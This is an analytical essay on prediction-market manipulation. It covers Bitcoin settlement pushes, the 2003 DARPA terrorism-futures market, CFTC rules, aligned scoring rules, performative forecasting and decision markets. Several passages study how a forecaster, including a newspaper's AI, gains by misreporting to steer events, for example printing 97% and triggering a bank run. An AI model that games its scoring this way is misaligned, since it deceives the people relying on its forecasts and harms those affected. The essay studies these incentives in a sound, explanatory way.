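Yet the fifteen-minute contract showed very little manipulation. After its launch, order flow in the ten seconds before settlement rose by only about 7%, and prices didn't reverse afterwards. There was enough money at stake to make manipulation worthwhile, since this was the most popular of Polymarket's short crypto contracts at the time. Even when the outcome was still undecided, trading increased modestly at most.

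The model doesn't explain this last result. Longer rounds should make close finishes rarer, but a push should still be worthwhile when the finish is close. Perhaps 96 rounds a day offered too few opportunities to justify writing the software, or perhaps nobody had thought of pushing the price yet. The evidence for averaging is better, because Polymarket changed the rule for an existing bet and the pushes mostly stopped.

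Some newer products have both protections. In April 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index. They run for a week or more and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines many people's orders. But Kalshi began offering fifteen-minute bets on gold and silver in August.

### Pushes against near-certain results

Manipulators mostly preferred close rounds. The researchers labelled 33.0% of undecided rounds as manipulated, compared with 9.1% of the others. Rounds that looked hopeless offered a larger return, since an Up contract that costs 1 cent pays $1 if a push succeeds.

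The likely reason is that a less likely outcome requires a larger price move, which costs more to cause. In the summer before the switch, the standard deviation of Bitcoin's price change over the last ten seconds of a round was 0.021%. If these changes follow a bell curve, an outcome with a 10% chance needs a move of about 0.027% in that time, and an outcome with a 1% chance needs about 0.049%. Large price jumps are more common than a bell curve implies, so the 1% outcome probably needs an even larger move. The Paris thermometer, by contrast, cost the same to tamper with at any odds.

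But 0.049% is still a small distance, and manipulators also pushed for unlikely outcomes. In 304 manipulated rounds, the push went against a side that Polymarket's traders had priced at 90% or more. The underdog won 34.2% of these rounds, compared with 1.0% of normal ones. That amounts to about 100 overturned results, compared with about 60 by the same calculation for undecided rounds. Undecided rounds can have a much higher rate of manipulation but fewer overturned results because there are far fewer of them. Anyone who bought the underdog for less than 10 cents in those 304 rounds would have got back more than three times their stake on average.

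Dai, Jia and Yu interpret these as deliberate attempts to overturn the result, but some probably weren't. In another 300 manipulated rounds, the push favoured a side already priced at 90% or more, where there was almost nothing to gain. Ordinary bursts of buying and selling would produce the same even split between pushes for and against the favourite. After the switch, 6.2% of rounds still had bursts large enough to count as manipulated, although pushing in the last ten seconds no longer worked. So it is hard to tell how many of the 100 upsets were deliberate.

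### When the tail is the best target

Whether it is better to cause an unlikely outcome or a fairly likely one depends on how quickly the cost and the gain increase as the outcome becomes less likely. The table compares the cost and the gain for a trader who pushes the price far enough to have a 90% chance of winning. It assumes that price changes follow a bell curve and that the cost of a push grows with the square of the distance, since pushing twice as far takes twice as much Bitcoin at twice the average markup. Each column is relative to its value for an outcome that was 50% likely before the push.

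| Chance before the push | Cost of the push | Gain with a fixed number of contracts | Gain in a log market | Gain with a fixed stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 11.6 | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1,124 |

With a fixed number of contracts, the gain from a push soon levels off as the odds lengthen, because no contract pays more than $1. This case is probably the closest match to the Bitcoin bets, since the manipulators built up their positions gradually during a round, to about 8,800 contracts between them by the close, and could buy only as many as others would sell. If those contracts have fallen to 1 cent, a successful push recovers nearly all of their face value, but the push is expensive. For one trader with 8,800 contracts, a push that raises the chance of winning to 90% adds $3,520 to their expected value at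 even odds and $7,832 at 1%. The 1% round is the better target only if a push at even odds costs less than about $620.

In a log market, which uses an automated market maker, the unlikely outcome is the better bet in this example because the gain grows slightly faster than the cost. A trader who can invest a fixed sum at the displayed price should strongly prefer the unlikely outcome, if enough people will take the other side. At 0.1 cents a contract, a $500 stake requires others to risk almost $500,000.

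In general, an unlikely outcome is the best target if choosing it over a more likely one raises the gain more than the cost. When the cost is the same at any odds, this is true under all three kinds of pay. When the cost rises as the outcome gets less likely, whether it is true depends on how large a bet other people will accept at long odds.

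## The terrorism-futures market of 2003 and payment rules that do not reward harm

Someone who heats a thermometer or pushes the price of Bitcoin to win a bet mostly costs other bettors money, but a bet on an assassination could give someone a reason to carry one out. That fear ended the best-known government experiment with prediction markets, the Policy Analysis Market (PAM). PAM was a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to forecast instability in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it on 28 July 2003, and the secretary of defense cancelled it the next morning.

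### What people would have traded

DARPA began funding research on prediction markets in 2001. Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the log market's scoring rule, helped design PAM. He writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that the plan covered eight countries. Every quarter, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with US military activity and financial involvement there. They would also forecast a few wider figures, such as world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. That made about a hundred markets, not counting combinations such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

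An early trial went badly, as a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. In later experiments six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, and an automated market maker gave the most accurate results. The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise the market maker, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. Trading was due to start on 1 September with a hundred testers and open to the public in January 2004. The project would give each tester $100.

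In *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), the senators described PAM as a federal betting parlour on atrocities. They had found examples on its website, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Hanson calls the accusation false. He writes that the team never planned to let people bet on individual attacks, and that the president of Net Exchange, the firm building the market, had put the Arafat and missile examples in the faint background of a sample screen to add colour.

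His denial covers less than it seems to, because the real list included Western casualties of terrorism, a number that an attacker could raise. But nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusation was correct, or whether they could drop the offending parts.

### Stakes and detection

Ron Wyden asked why terrorists wouldn't "just hop online and start betting", either to make money or to mislead the authorities about their plans. He gave the example of someone who expects a prime minister's assassination and buys contracts on it at 5 cents.

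Hanson replied that terrorists who bet on their own plans would be giving up information for money. *Roll the bones* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him as saying, "We're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do." The small size of the bets also supported his argument. If the team had divided the $50,000 evenly among a hundred yes-or-no markets, each using the log rule and opening at 50%, a terrorist could have put $30 on an attack priced at 1%. That bet would have pushed the price to about 5% and made about $1,170 if the attack happened, which is too little for anyone to organise one.

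The argument about information is weaker. Anyone with $30 and a hunch could move the price from 1% to 5%, so analysts would soon learn not to treat such a jump as a warning. Other traders would probably push the price back down, and the terrorist could then bet again under another name. Wyden pointed out that, according to the website, a trader needed only a user name and some money.

Small stakes also make deception cheap. The economist Rajiv Sethi (2026) recalls the worry that terrorists might mislead intelligence agencies by betting against an attack they were planning. In the same hypothetical market, lowering the price from 5% to 1% would take about $1,160, or 40 accounts betting roughly $30 each. The group would lose all of it when the attack took place, but might accept that loss to mislead the Pentagon. PAM's team took price manipulation seriously and ran laboratory experiments on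 it from the start.

Hanson's later post, *Market Sabotage is Rare*, puts more weight on the chance of getting caught. It concludes that successful sabotage for profit seems limited to individuals who trade with their own money, do the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. A terrorist cell fits that description poorly, since police investigate an attack much harder than a warehouse fire. One reader objected that stock traders are unusually law-abiding, and that past poisonings of horses would be a better guide to betting markets than past poisonings of executives.

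Hanson was probably right about profit under PAM as designed. But his argument relies on bets being small, and a market that became useful would attract larger ones.

### Forbidding the bets

The simplest remedy is to forbid some bets. In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains, the Act's "Special Rule" also lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, find certain contracts contrary to the public interest. The rule covers contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and any similar activity that the CFTC adds.

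In 2011 the CFTC turned this power into a ban on all five categories. According to the law firm Cahill, the ban did not define the categories or specifically require the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, so nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute. The agency dropped its appeal in one such case in May 2025, after a change of administration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In February 2026 the agency withdrew a two-year-old proposal to define the categories more precisely.

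The CFTC proposed a replacement in June 2026 and had approved it by early December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* reports that the new rule bans nothing automatically, but the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The agency must start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and the exchange can respond with changes or safeguards. If the CFTC issues no order within 90 days, the contract may stay listed, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so it can't apply before February 2027.

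During a review, the CFTC will weigh the risk of manipulation and faulty settlement against the contract's value for hedging and price discovery. But a contract gets this review only if its settlement depends on one of the listed activities. A contract on Western casualties of terrorism would qualify, but one on a Middle Eastern country's economic growth would not, even though an attack could determine how it settles.

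The listed subjects also have little to do with how easily someone could cause the event. Reading out a list of buzzwords at the end of an earnings call was easy for Brian Armstrong, but it is neither war nor terrorism. For bets like that, the CFTC relies on the general requirement about manipulation. In September 2026 it warned exchanges about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before they list such bets.

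This arrangement depends on exchanges telling the CFTC what they plan to list. In November EconoTimes reported that the agency was examining whether Kalshi had done so properly, including in some submissions about the weather. The new rule, like the proposal described in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), also covers only exchanges registered with the CFTC. People already bet on wars elsewhere, including on Polymarket.

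A ban also gives up the forecast, and a government has more reason to want forecasts of attacks than of most other things.

### Making harm unprofitable

A principal who still wants the forecast can try to pay for it in a way that makes harm unprofitable. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the principal's interests. Its examples of the problem include terrorism markets and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might encourage an employee to sabotage the product.

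Suppose the principal puts a value on each outcome and the forecaster can change the probabilities at no cost. A payment rule is aligned if she can never raise her expected pay by lowering the principal's expected value. This assumption about cost is deliberately pessimistic. If harm is unprofitable even then, the principal doesn't need to estimate what an attack would cost.

Here is a rule that works when the only question is whether there will be an attack. Let p be the reported chance of no attack. The forecaster receives $1,000 × (2p − p²) if there is no attack, and pays $1,000 × p² if there is one. When the true chance of no attack is q, she expects

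$1,000 × [ q² − (p − q)² ]

so she does best to report p = q, and an honest report earns $1,000 × q² on average. At 99% that is $980.10.

Causing an attack reduces q to zero. If she causes one before she reports, her best report is 0% and she gets nothing. If she has already reported 99%, she has to pay $980.10, whereas she would otherwise have expected to receive that much.

The rule works like a shop that sells only bets that there will be no attack. A forecaster who reports 99% in effect buys 1,980 contracts, each paying $1 if there is no attack, for $980.10, about half of what they are worth. A forecaster who reports 0% buys none.

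Collecting $980.10 from a forecaster after an attack might be difficult. The principal can avoid having to collect money by adding $1,000 to every payment, which does not change the incentives.

### Which rules are aligned

Shi and colleagues characterise all principal-aligned proper scoring rules. They derive the result from the payment an honest forecaster can expect at each set of probabilities.

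If two sets of probabilities are equally good for the principal, they must earn the forecaster the same pay. Otherwise she could gain by shifting the world from the lower-paying set to the higher-paying one, even if this did the principal a little harm. Her pay for an honest forecast can therefore depend only on the principal's expected value, V, and can't rise when V falls.

Honesty adds one more condition. Each possible report fixes what she receives in each outcome, so her expected pay from that report is a straight line when plotted against V. An honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, and the highest of several straight lines forms a curve that bends upward. Her honest pay must therefore be a function g(V) that never decreases and never bends downward. Any such function gives an aligned rule. If she reports probabilities with expected value V, and an outcome worth v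 to the principal then happens, she receives

g(V) + g′(V) × (v − V)

where g′ is the slope of g. The rule for attacks has g(V) = $1,000 × V², with a value of 1 for no attack and 0 for an attack.

The ordinary quadratic score isn't aligned, because it pays as much for certainty that an attack will happen as for certainty that it won't. The principal can fix this by adding a bonus whenever there is no attack. If b is $1,000 and the bonus is $2,000, each payment becomes twice that of the rule above, plus $1,000. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it gives no one a reason to lie.

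No fixed bonus can do the same for the log score. As a forecaster's reported chance of an attack approaches 100%, the amount she gains if the attack happens rather than not grows without limit. The principal would have to refuse extreme reports or choose another score.

Even with a single forecaster, an aligned rule can only pay for an honest estimate of V. Suppose the principal values no attack at 1, a minor attack at 0.5 and a major attack at 0. One forecaster is sure there will be a minor attack. Another thinks a major attack and no attack are equally likely. V is 0.5 in both cases, so both expect $250, and either could submit the other's forecast without losing anything on average. An intelligence agency would badly want to know which forecast was right, but the rule gives forecasters no reason to tell it.

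### Paying every forecaster in full

The payment rule for attacks is no longer aligned under relative pay, which rewards each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. The table compares a forecaster's expected pay under the two methods when the last report gave a 99% chance of no attack.

| What the forecaster does | Full payment | Payment for the improvement only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 99% and does nothing | $980.10 | $0 |
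| Makes an attack impossible and reports 100% | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Causes an attack and reports 0% | $0 | $980.10 |
| Learns that others will attack and reports 0% | $0 | $980.10 |
| Learns that others will attack but reports 99% | −$980.10 | $0 |

Under both schemes, a forecaster who learns of a coming attack is $980.10 better off revealing it than repeating the 99% forecast, so both reward honesty equally. With full payment, revealing the attack only saves her from a loss, but with payment for improvement it earns her a profit. That profit attracts attackers, who can collect it by making the same report.

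Wyden told reporters that anyone with inside information about an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. Payment for improvement discourages an informant from calling, because she earns $980.10 if the attack goes ahead but only 10 cents if the FBI stops it. With full payment, she earns $1,000 if the FBI stops the attack and nothing if it goes ahead.

An aligned rule can never pay more for bad news than for good, so it cannot include Hanson's bribe. This is a loss, because an outsider who hears of a plot has no reason to join a scheme that will pay her nothing, and a sign-up fee large enough to attract her would have to be paid to everyone else too.

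Full payment is also expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, any aligned mechanism costs the principal, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned.

To compare schemes fairly, we need to measure how strongly each one rewards people for thinking about their forecasts. Shi and colleagues define such a measure in an erratum to the paper. A rule provides incentive c if no fixed report, sent in without thought, can guarantee the forecaster an expected payment within c of the best possible. Under the rule for attacks, the safest such report is 50%. Its expected payment is at most $250 below the best possible, so c is $250.

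A market that uses the same scores also gives every trader a $250 incentive. If the market opens at 50%, it pays out at most $250 in total, no matter how many people trade.

An aligned scheme can't save money this way. Suppose a forecaster reports, without thought, that an attack is certain. If an attack happens, she must at least break even, or people who foresee attacks would refuse to take part. If no attack happens, alignment requires that she receive at least as much. Her report was then as wrong as possible, so an honest report that was 100% certain of no attack must have paid at least $250 more. The principal therefore owes each of the n forecasters at least $250 when they all correctly report that there will be no attack. For 100 forecasters, that is at least $25,000. The rule above would pay them $100,000, while the market would pay $250.

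With terrorism, this worst case is the usual one, since in most places and months no attack happens and everyone rightly expects none. According to the senators, PAM's website mentioned 10,000 traders. Its $50,000 subsidy would have come to $5 per trader, or about 5 cents per market. Traders could also have multiplied their pay by repeating the same forecast from several accounts, so the principal would have had to verify their identities.

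A principal can save money by asking fewer people, or by choosing forecasters who already have enough to lose if the bad outcome happens. In the market at 99%, a trader's stake in harm is largest if she reports 0%, which earns her $1,980 more if the bad outcome happens than if it doesn't. An employee who would lose a bonus of $1,980 or more if a product launch failed could therefore safely trade on the launch in such a market, and the company may be paying that bonus anyway.

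### Knowing which outcomes are bad

An aligned rule can protect only the values that the principal has written into it. Ranking the outcomes seems easy for a terrorist attack, but much of what PAM covered was harder to rank, such as US military activity in a country or the effect of withdrawing troops. The sample contracts included US recognition of Palestine, which some Americans would celebrate and others would try to stop. If the principal ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, the rule rewards the forecaster for bringing about the worse one.

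A principal who can't decide which of two outcomes is worse has to pay the same for both to be sure of not rewarding the worse one. An honest forecaster then expects the same pay whatever she believes, so she has no reason to think about her answer. When Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to principals who are unsure of their own values and to forecasters whose actions are limited, they find a richer set of aligned rules but a similar overpayment.

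The outcomes also have to include everything the principal cares about. A forecaster paid for the absence of attacks in one city would profit by persuading the attackers to choose another. As with the Paris thermometer, payment also depends on what the resolution source reports. PAM would have relied on the Economist Intelligence Unit to judge how much instability each country had seen. Under the rule for attacks, a forecaster who has reported 99% would be $1,980 better off if she hid an attack from the judge.

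### Bets placed elsewhere

A forecaster can undo all of this by betting in another market. Suppose that market charges 1 cent for a contract on the attack that pays $1. She buys 1,000 contracts for $10 and profits $990 if the attack happens, more than the $980.10 she gives up under the aligned rule. Multiplying her pay by ten doesn't help much, because she can then bet $100.

Bans on such contracts would therefore make aligned payments more effective, since they remove the cheapest way to bet on an attack. But the CFTC's rule doesn't cover investments that lose value after an attack, such as airline shares. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, defended PAM by arguing that terrorists could make money far more easily and more anonymously in ordinary financial markets. That is a good reason to think PAM would have added little temptation, but it also means that no payment rule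 for PAM could have removed the temptation that already existed. *Market Sabotage is Rare* reports that the 9/11 Commission looked for trades that had profited from advance knowledge of the attacks and found none.

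## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster who cannot act on the world directly can still change the probability of an event if people act on her forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction. If she announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Announcing a traffic jam on one road can instead prevent the jam if drivers take another road.

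In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist. The forecaster has to find a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction-market prices may also sway donors and journalists, though the evidence is mixed.

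Finding the fixed point is one problem. Getting the forecaster to report it is another.

### The report that pays best

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports p. She knows f and the principal doesn't. Suppose the event has a 40% chance if she says nothing, and her readers' reaction moves it halfway towards whatever she announces:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The probability becomes 50% if she reports 60%, and 30% if she reports 20%. Only a report of 40% matches the probability it produces, so 40% is the fixed point.

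Another report would pay her more than this one. The table shows her expected absolute pay under the log score with b = $1,000. Part of her loss comes from the outcome's unpredictability, and she would lose that much even if her report were perfectly accurate. The rest comes from the gap between her report and the resulting probability. The expected loss under any proper score splits this way, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

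| Report | Resulting probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | $673 | $0 | −$673 |
| 30% | 35% | $647 | $6 | −$653 |
| 18% | 29% | $600 | $38 | −$638 |
| 10% | 25% | $562 | $92 | −$655 |
| 5% | 22.5% | $533 | $181 | −$714 |

Her best report is about 18%, after which the event has a probability of about 29%. She knows that 18% is wrong, but she reports it because a 29% event is easier to predict than a 40% event, and that gain outweighs the accuracy she gives up.

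### Why the fixed point almost never pays best

If she lowers her report from 40% to 39%, the event's probability falls to 39.5%. She gains $2.08 because the outcome is slightly more predictable, and loses 5 cents because her report is half a point off. Small errors near the correct report cost her very little, while even a small change in the event's probability can earn her more.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. Let g(p) be her stake in the event, meaning how much more she earns if it happens than if it doesn't, once she has reported p. At her best report, unless that is 0% or 100%,

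f′(p) × g(p) = g′(p) × [p − f(p)]

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. The left side is what she gains by shifting the probability a little further, and the right side is what the shift costs her in accuracy. At a fixed point the right side is zero, so the left side would have to be zero too. That happens only if she has no stake in the event, which under the log and quadratic scores means a fixed point at exactly 50%, or if her readers don't react to small changes in the report. Both would be coincidences. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that her best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero.

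### How large the error gets

By the same equation, the error equals the slope of f times g/g′. Under the log score, g/g′ stays between about −0.224 and 0.224, so with a slope of 0.5 her report can be off by up to 11 percentage points, as it is in the example above. Under the quadratic score, the limit for the same slope is 25 points. With the same readers she would report 0%, and the event would then have a one in five chance of happening.

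A principal could look for a scoring rule that makes g/g′ tiny, and such rules exist for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues use stakes that grow exponentially with the report. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the error is the slope of f divided by K, so K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.5.

But a small misreport near 67% then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one part of the range and a few cents in another, and they expect that an AI system trained on such a rule might predict badly where the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes this uneven.

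With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can guarantee an error below a certain size for any amount of influence the forecaster has. When the influence is small, this minimum shrinks only in proportion to it.

To see how large errors typically are, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score, with a thousand randomly chosen linear responses to the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. These are toy responses, and nobody knows how strongly real readers would react.

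### A bank run and an outbreak

If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, and if its slope is also always below 1, it has exactly one. A steeper f can have several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could truthfully print any of the three. Depositors grow calmer if the forecast is a little below 60% and more alarmed if it is a little above.

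Under absolute log pay, reports of 10% and 90% each give the forecaster an expected pay of −$325, because they are equally predictable, but she can do better than either. The best of the low reports is 5%, which makes the probability of a run about 9% and her expected pay −$301. The best of the high reports is 97%, which makes the probability 94% and her expected pay −$252. She prints 97% because its expected pay is $49 higher, and the bank very probably fails as a result.

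The exponential rule would make her more accurate but would also lead her to the fixed point near 90%, since her stake in the event is always positive. A principal who knows that bank runs are bad can reverse the rule so that it favours 10%. Like Shi and colleagues' aligned payments, this requires someone to know in advance which outcome is worse.

When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and doing nothing always leads to one, so every forecast is wrong. Under log pay, the forecaster does best by saying exactly 50%. The policymakers then do nothing, the outbreak happens, and she loses $693. A forecast of 51% would have prevented the outbreak, but she would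 have lost $713.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always be right on average, however abruptly people react. Here she could pick 50% or 51% by the toss of a coin, and outbreaks would follow about half the time. Perdomo also shows how little this can be worth: forecasts that pass every such test of accuracy may explain none of the variation in what happens. (Boeken and colleagues prefer to ask for forecasts conditional on what the policymakers do, which brings problems of its own.)

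### Audits and fixed salaries

Audits might keep the forecaster honest if scores can't. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the problem. The forecaster is penalized if she fails it, and she is more likely to fail the further her report is from the event's original probability.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no penalty can make the forecaster fully truthful unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. This is because, as with the report of 39%, a tiny misreport affects the outcome but carries almost no risk of failing the audit.

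Large penalties bring her close. Suppose the readers are those from the first example and the chance of failing is the square of the error, so that a 10-point misreport fails 1% of the time. Under the quadratic score, she reports 30% instead of 40% if the penalty is half the largest possible loss on the forecast, and 39% if it is five times that loss.

The forecaster reports truthfully again if the principal stops scoring her forecasts and pays her a fixed salary. Her report then affects her pay only through the audit, and she avoids the audit penalty by telling the truth.

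Chan doubts that this would carry over to algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would penalise one. The audit also works only if the auditor can recognise the true probability, and a false forecast may look just as plausible. A bank that misreports a figure leaves documents that a court can subpoena, but an auditor who could tell 39% from 40% by studying the question would hardly need the forecaster. And a salary gives the forecaster no reason to find out the probability, except to the extent that the audit can catch ignorance as well as lies.

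It is debatable whether a truthful forecaster should report the probability before her forecast or the one after it. In one of Chan's two models, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. If a candidate has an 80% chance before the forecast, Chan counts a report of 80% as truthful, but publishing it lowers the chance to 69%. A report of about 73% would match the candidate's chance after publication.

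### Paying only for accuracy

The table for the first example suggests another remedy, which is to penalize the forecaster only for inaccuracy and not for unpredictability. A report of 40% would then be the only one without a penalty. In the bank example, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would all carry no penalty, so she would have no reason to prefer or avoid a run.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this works whenever a correct forecast exists, and that no ordinary scoring rule can do the same in general. The difficulty is measuring inaccuracy when nobody knows the true probability. A single outcome isn't enough. If the same forecast precedes n similar events, and a share s of them happen, they estimate the inaccuracy as

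(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the gap that luck would produce on average. The formula needs at least two events, so it is easy to apply to traffic on successive evenings but hard to apply to the failure of a particular bank.

Where it can be used, this kind of pay would also remove the incentive to use an actuator, because an accurate forecaster earns the same whatever the event's probability. A forecaster who couldn't estimate that probability well might still gain by making the event certain.

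### Influence that comes free with the report

The trader who raised an event's probability from 1% to 90% spent money to do so and then honestly reported 90%. A forecaster who can influence events only through her readers has to use the same number to influence an event and to report its probability. She spends no money, but she usually has to say something false to have an influence.

This makes her easier to catch than the trader, whose record was perfectly calibrated. The forecaster in the first example says 18%, and the event happens 29% of the time, a gap that would probably show up within a hundred similar questions. Noticing the difference between 97% and 94% would take nearly two hundred bank runs.

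Absolute pay also encourages her to make likely outcomes even more likely. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and her readers again move its probability halfway towards her report. She reports 0.13%, and the probability falls to 0.57%. She gains about $17, and if the event is a disaster, everyone else benefits too. Absolute pay is dangerous in cases like the bank run, where the forecaster can choose between two predictable outcomes and one of them is terrible.

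### Against a forecast that is already fixed

If the forecaster is instead paid relative to a reference forecast of 1%, fixed before she reports, she in effect gets a $4,595 bonus when the event happens. The bonus can change her report because she can affect the event; otherwise, it would be a matter of luck.

In the table, the reference equals the honest forecast, which for the bank is the calm fixed point of 10%. The last column compares the forecaster's best report with one that repeats the honest forecast.

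| Event | Pay | Best report | Resulting probability | Gain over the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance if she says nothing | Absolute | 0.13% | 0.57% | $17 |
| 1% chance if she says nothing | Relative to 1% | 84% | 43% | $835 |
| 40% chance if she says nothing | Absolute | 18% | 29% | $35 |
| 40% chance if she says nothing | Relative to 40% | 55% | 48% | $0.23 |
| Bank run | Absolute | 97% | 94% | $73 |
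| Bank run | Relative to 10% | 98% | 94% | $1,916 |

The change in pay reverses her behaviour for the 1% event. She had been making it even less likely, but now she announces that it will probably happen, which raises its chance to 43%. Her motive is the same as in a tail intervention, although she has spent nothing and hired nobody.

She has little incentive to cause the 40% event, because the bonus for doing so is only $405, and she gives up nearly all of what she gains by exaggerating.

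Under relative pay, the forecaster's best report depends heavily on how much influence she has. Readers who move the probability of a 1% event halfway to her report are very credulous. If they moved it less than about 28% of the way, her best report would be an honest 1%. Just above that level, her best report jumps almost directly to about 41%. Absolute pay has no such threshold, and distorts her report a little however weak her influence is. So relative pay may look harmless while a forecaster is obscure, then quite suddenly become harmful as people begin to trust her.

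Relative pay rewards her when the earlier forecast turns out wrong in either direction, so it doesn't always favour the disaster. If that forecast had been 90% because depositors were already panicking, she would do best to print 5%. The chance of a run would then fall to 8%, and she would earn about $1,815.

Oesterheld and colleagues say in passing that subtracting another trader's score makes no difference in their model of a prediction market. This is right only for a trader who can't noticeably move the outcome. Their main result about markets is that traders who each have very little influence end up close to a fixed point.

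The reference also has to stay fixed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies forecasters who all know the same facts and are paid for beating one another. If one of them makes the outcome more predictable, the others' scores improve as much as hers, so she gains nothing. If a rival foresaw that she would announce 84% and quietly submitted 43%, she would lose about $451 on average.

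## Decision markets and conditional forecasts

In the Covid example, no single public forecast could be correct, so Boeken and colleagues ask for two, one for each policy. The forecaster can then truthfully say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and the policymakers choose distancing. A forecast made separately for each possible action is called a conditional forecast. A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of action.

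The policymakers see only what happens under the policy they choose. They can't check the forecast for the other policy, so a forecaster can lie about it safely.

### Hiring one of two developers

Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts in a decision market, a set of markets that forecast the result of each possible action. The principal takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all trades on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time.

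Suppose the market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she raises A's forecast to 70% and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B, cancels the trades on A and pays her nothing.

Suppose she also pushes B's forecast down to 69%, and nobody corrects it before the market closes, so the manager hires A. Under the log rule with b = $1,000, she expects to earn about $22 for improving A's forecast. Her lie about B costs her nothing, but it lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

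### Why honesty fails when the best-looking action always wins

Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem formally, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, as Hudson retells it, a principal who wants a good outcome chooses between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. A single forecaster earns absolute log pay. If she is honest, the principal takes the first action and she expects to lose $693. If she says that the first action has only a 20% chance, the principal takes the second, and she expects to lose $562 because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

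In these two examples, absolute pay gives the forecaster a motive to steer the principal towards the most predictable action, while relative pay gives her a motive to steer the manager towards the action on which the market was most wrong.

Hudson gives a medical example of the first motive. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A forecaster under absolute log pay earns the most by reporting truthfully on ordinary care and saying that extra care is even deadlier. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and she earns about $175 more per patient because a 90% chance of death leaves less uncertainty than a 20% chance.

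Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that honest forecasting pays best when the principal always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without revealing which outcomes he prefers. They also found that no scoring rule, symmetric or not, ensures this in a decision market, where forecasters are paid according to how their forecasts score relative to the previous ones.

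Chen and colleagues extend the result to any market in which some action has no chance of being taken. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about what would happen if that action were taken. Nobody will observe that outcome, so any given report earns both forecasters the same expected pay. If the first forecaster does best by reporting honestly, the second does best by making the same report, even though she doesn't believe it.

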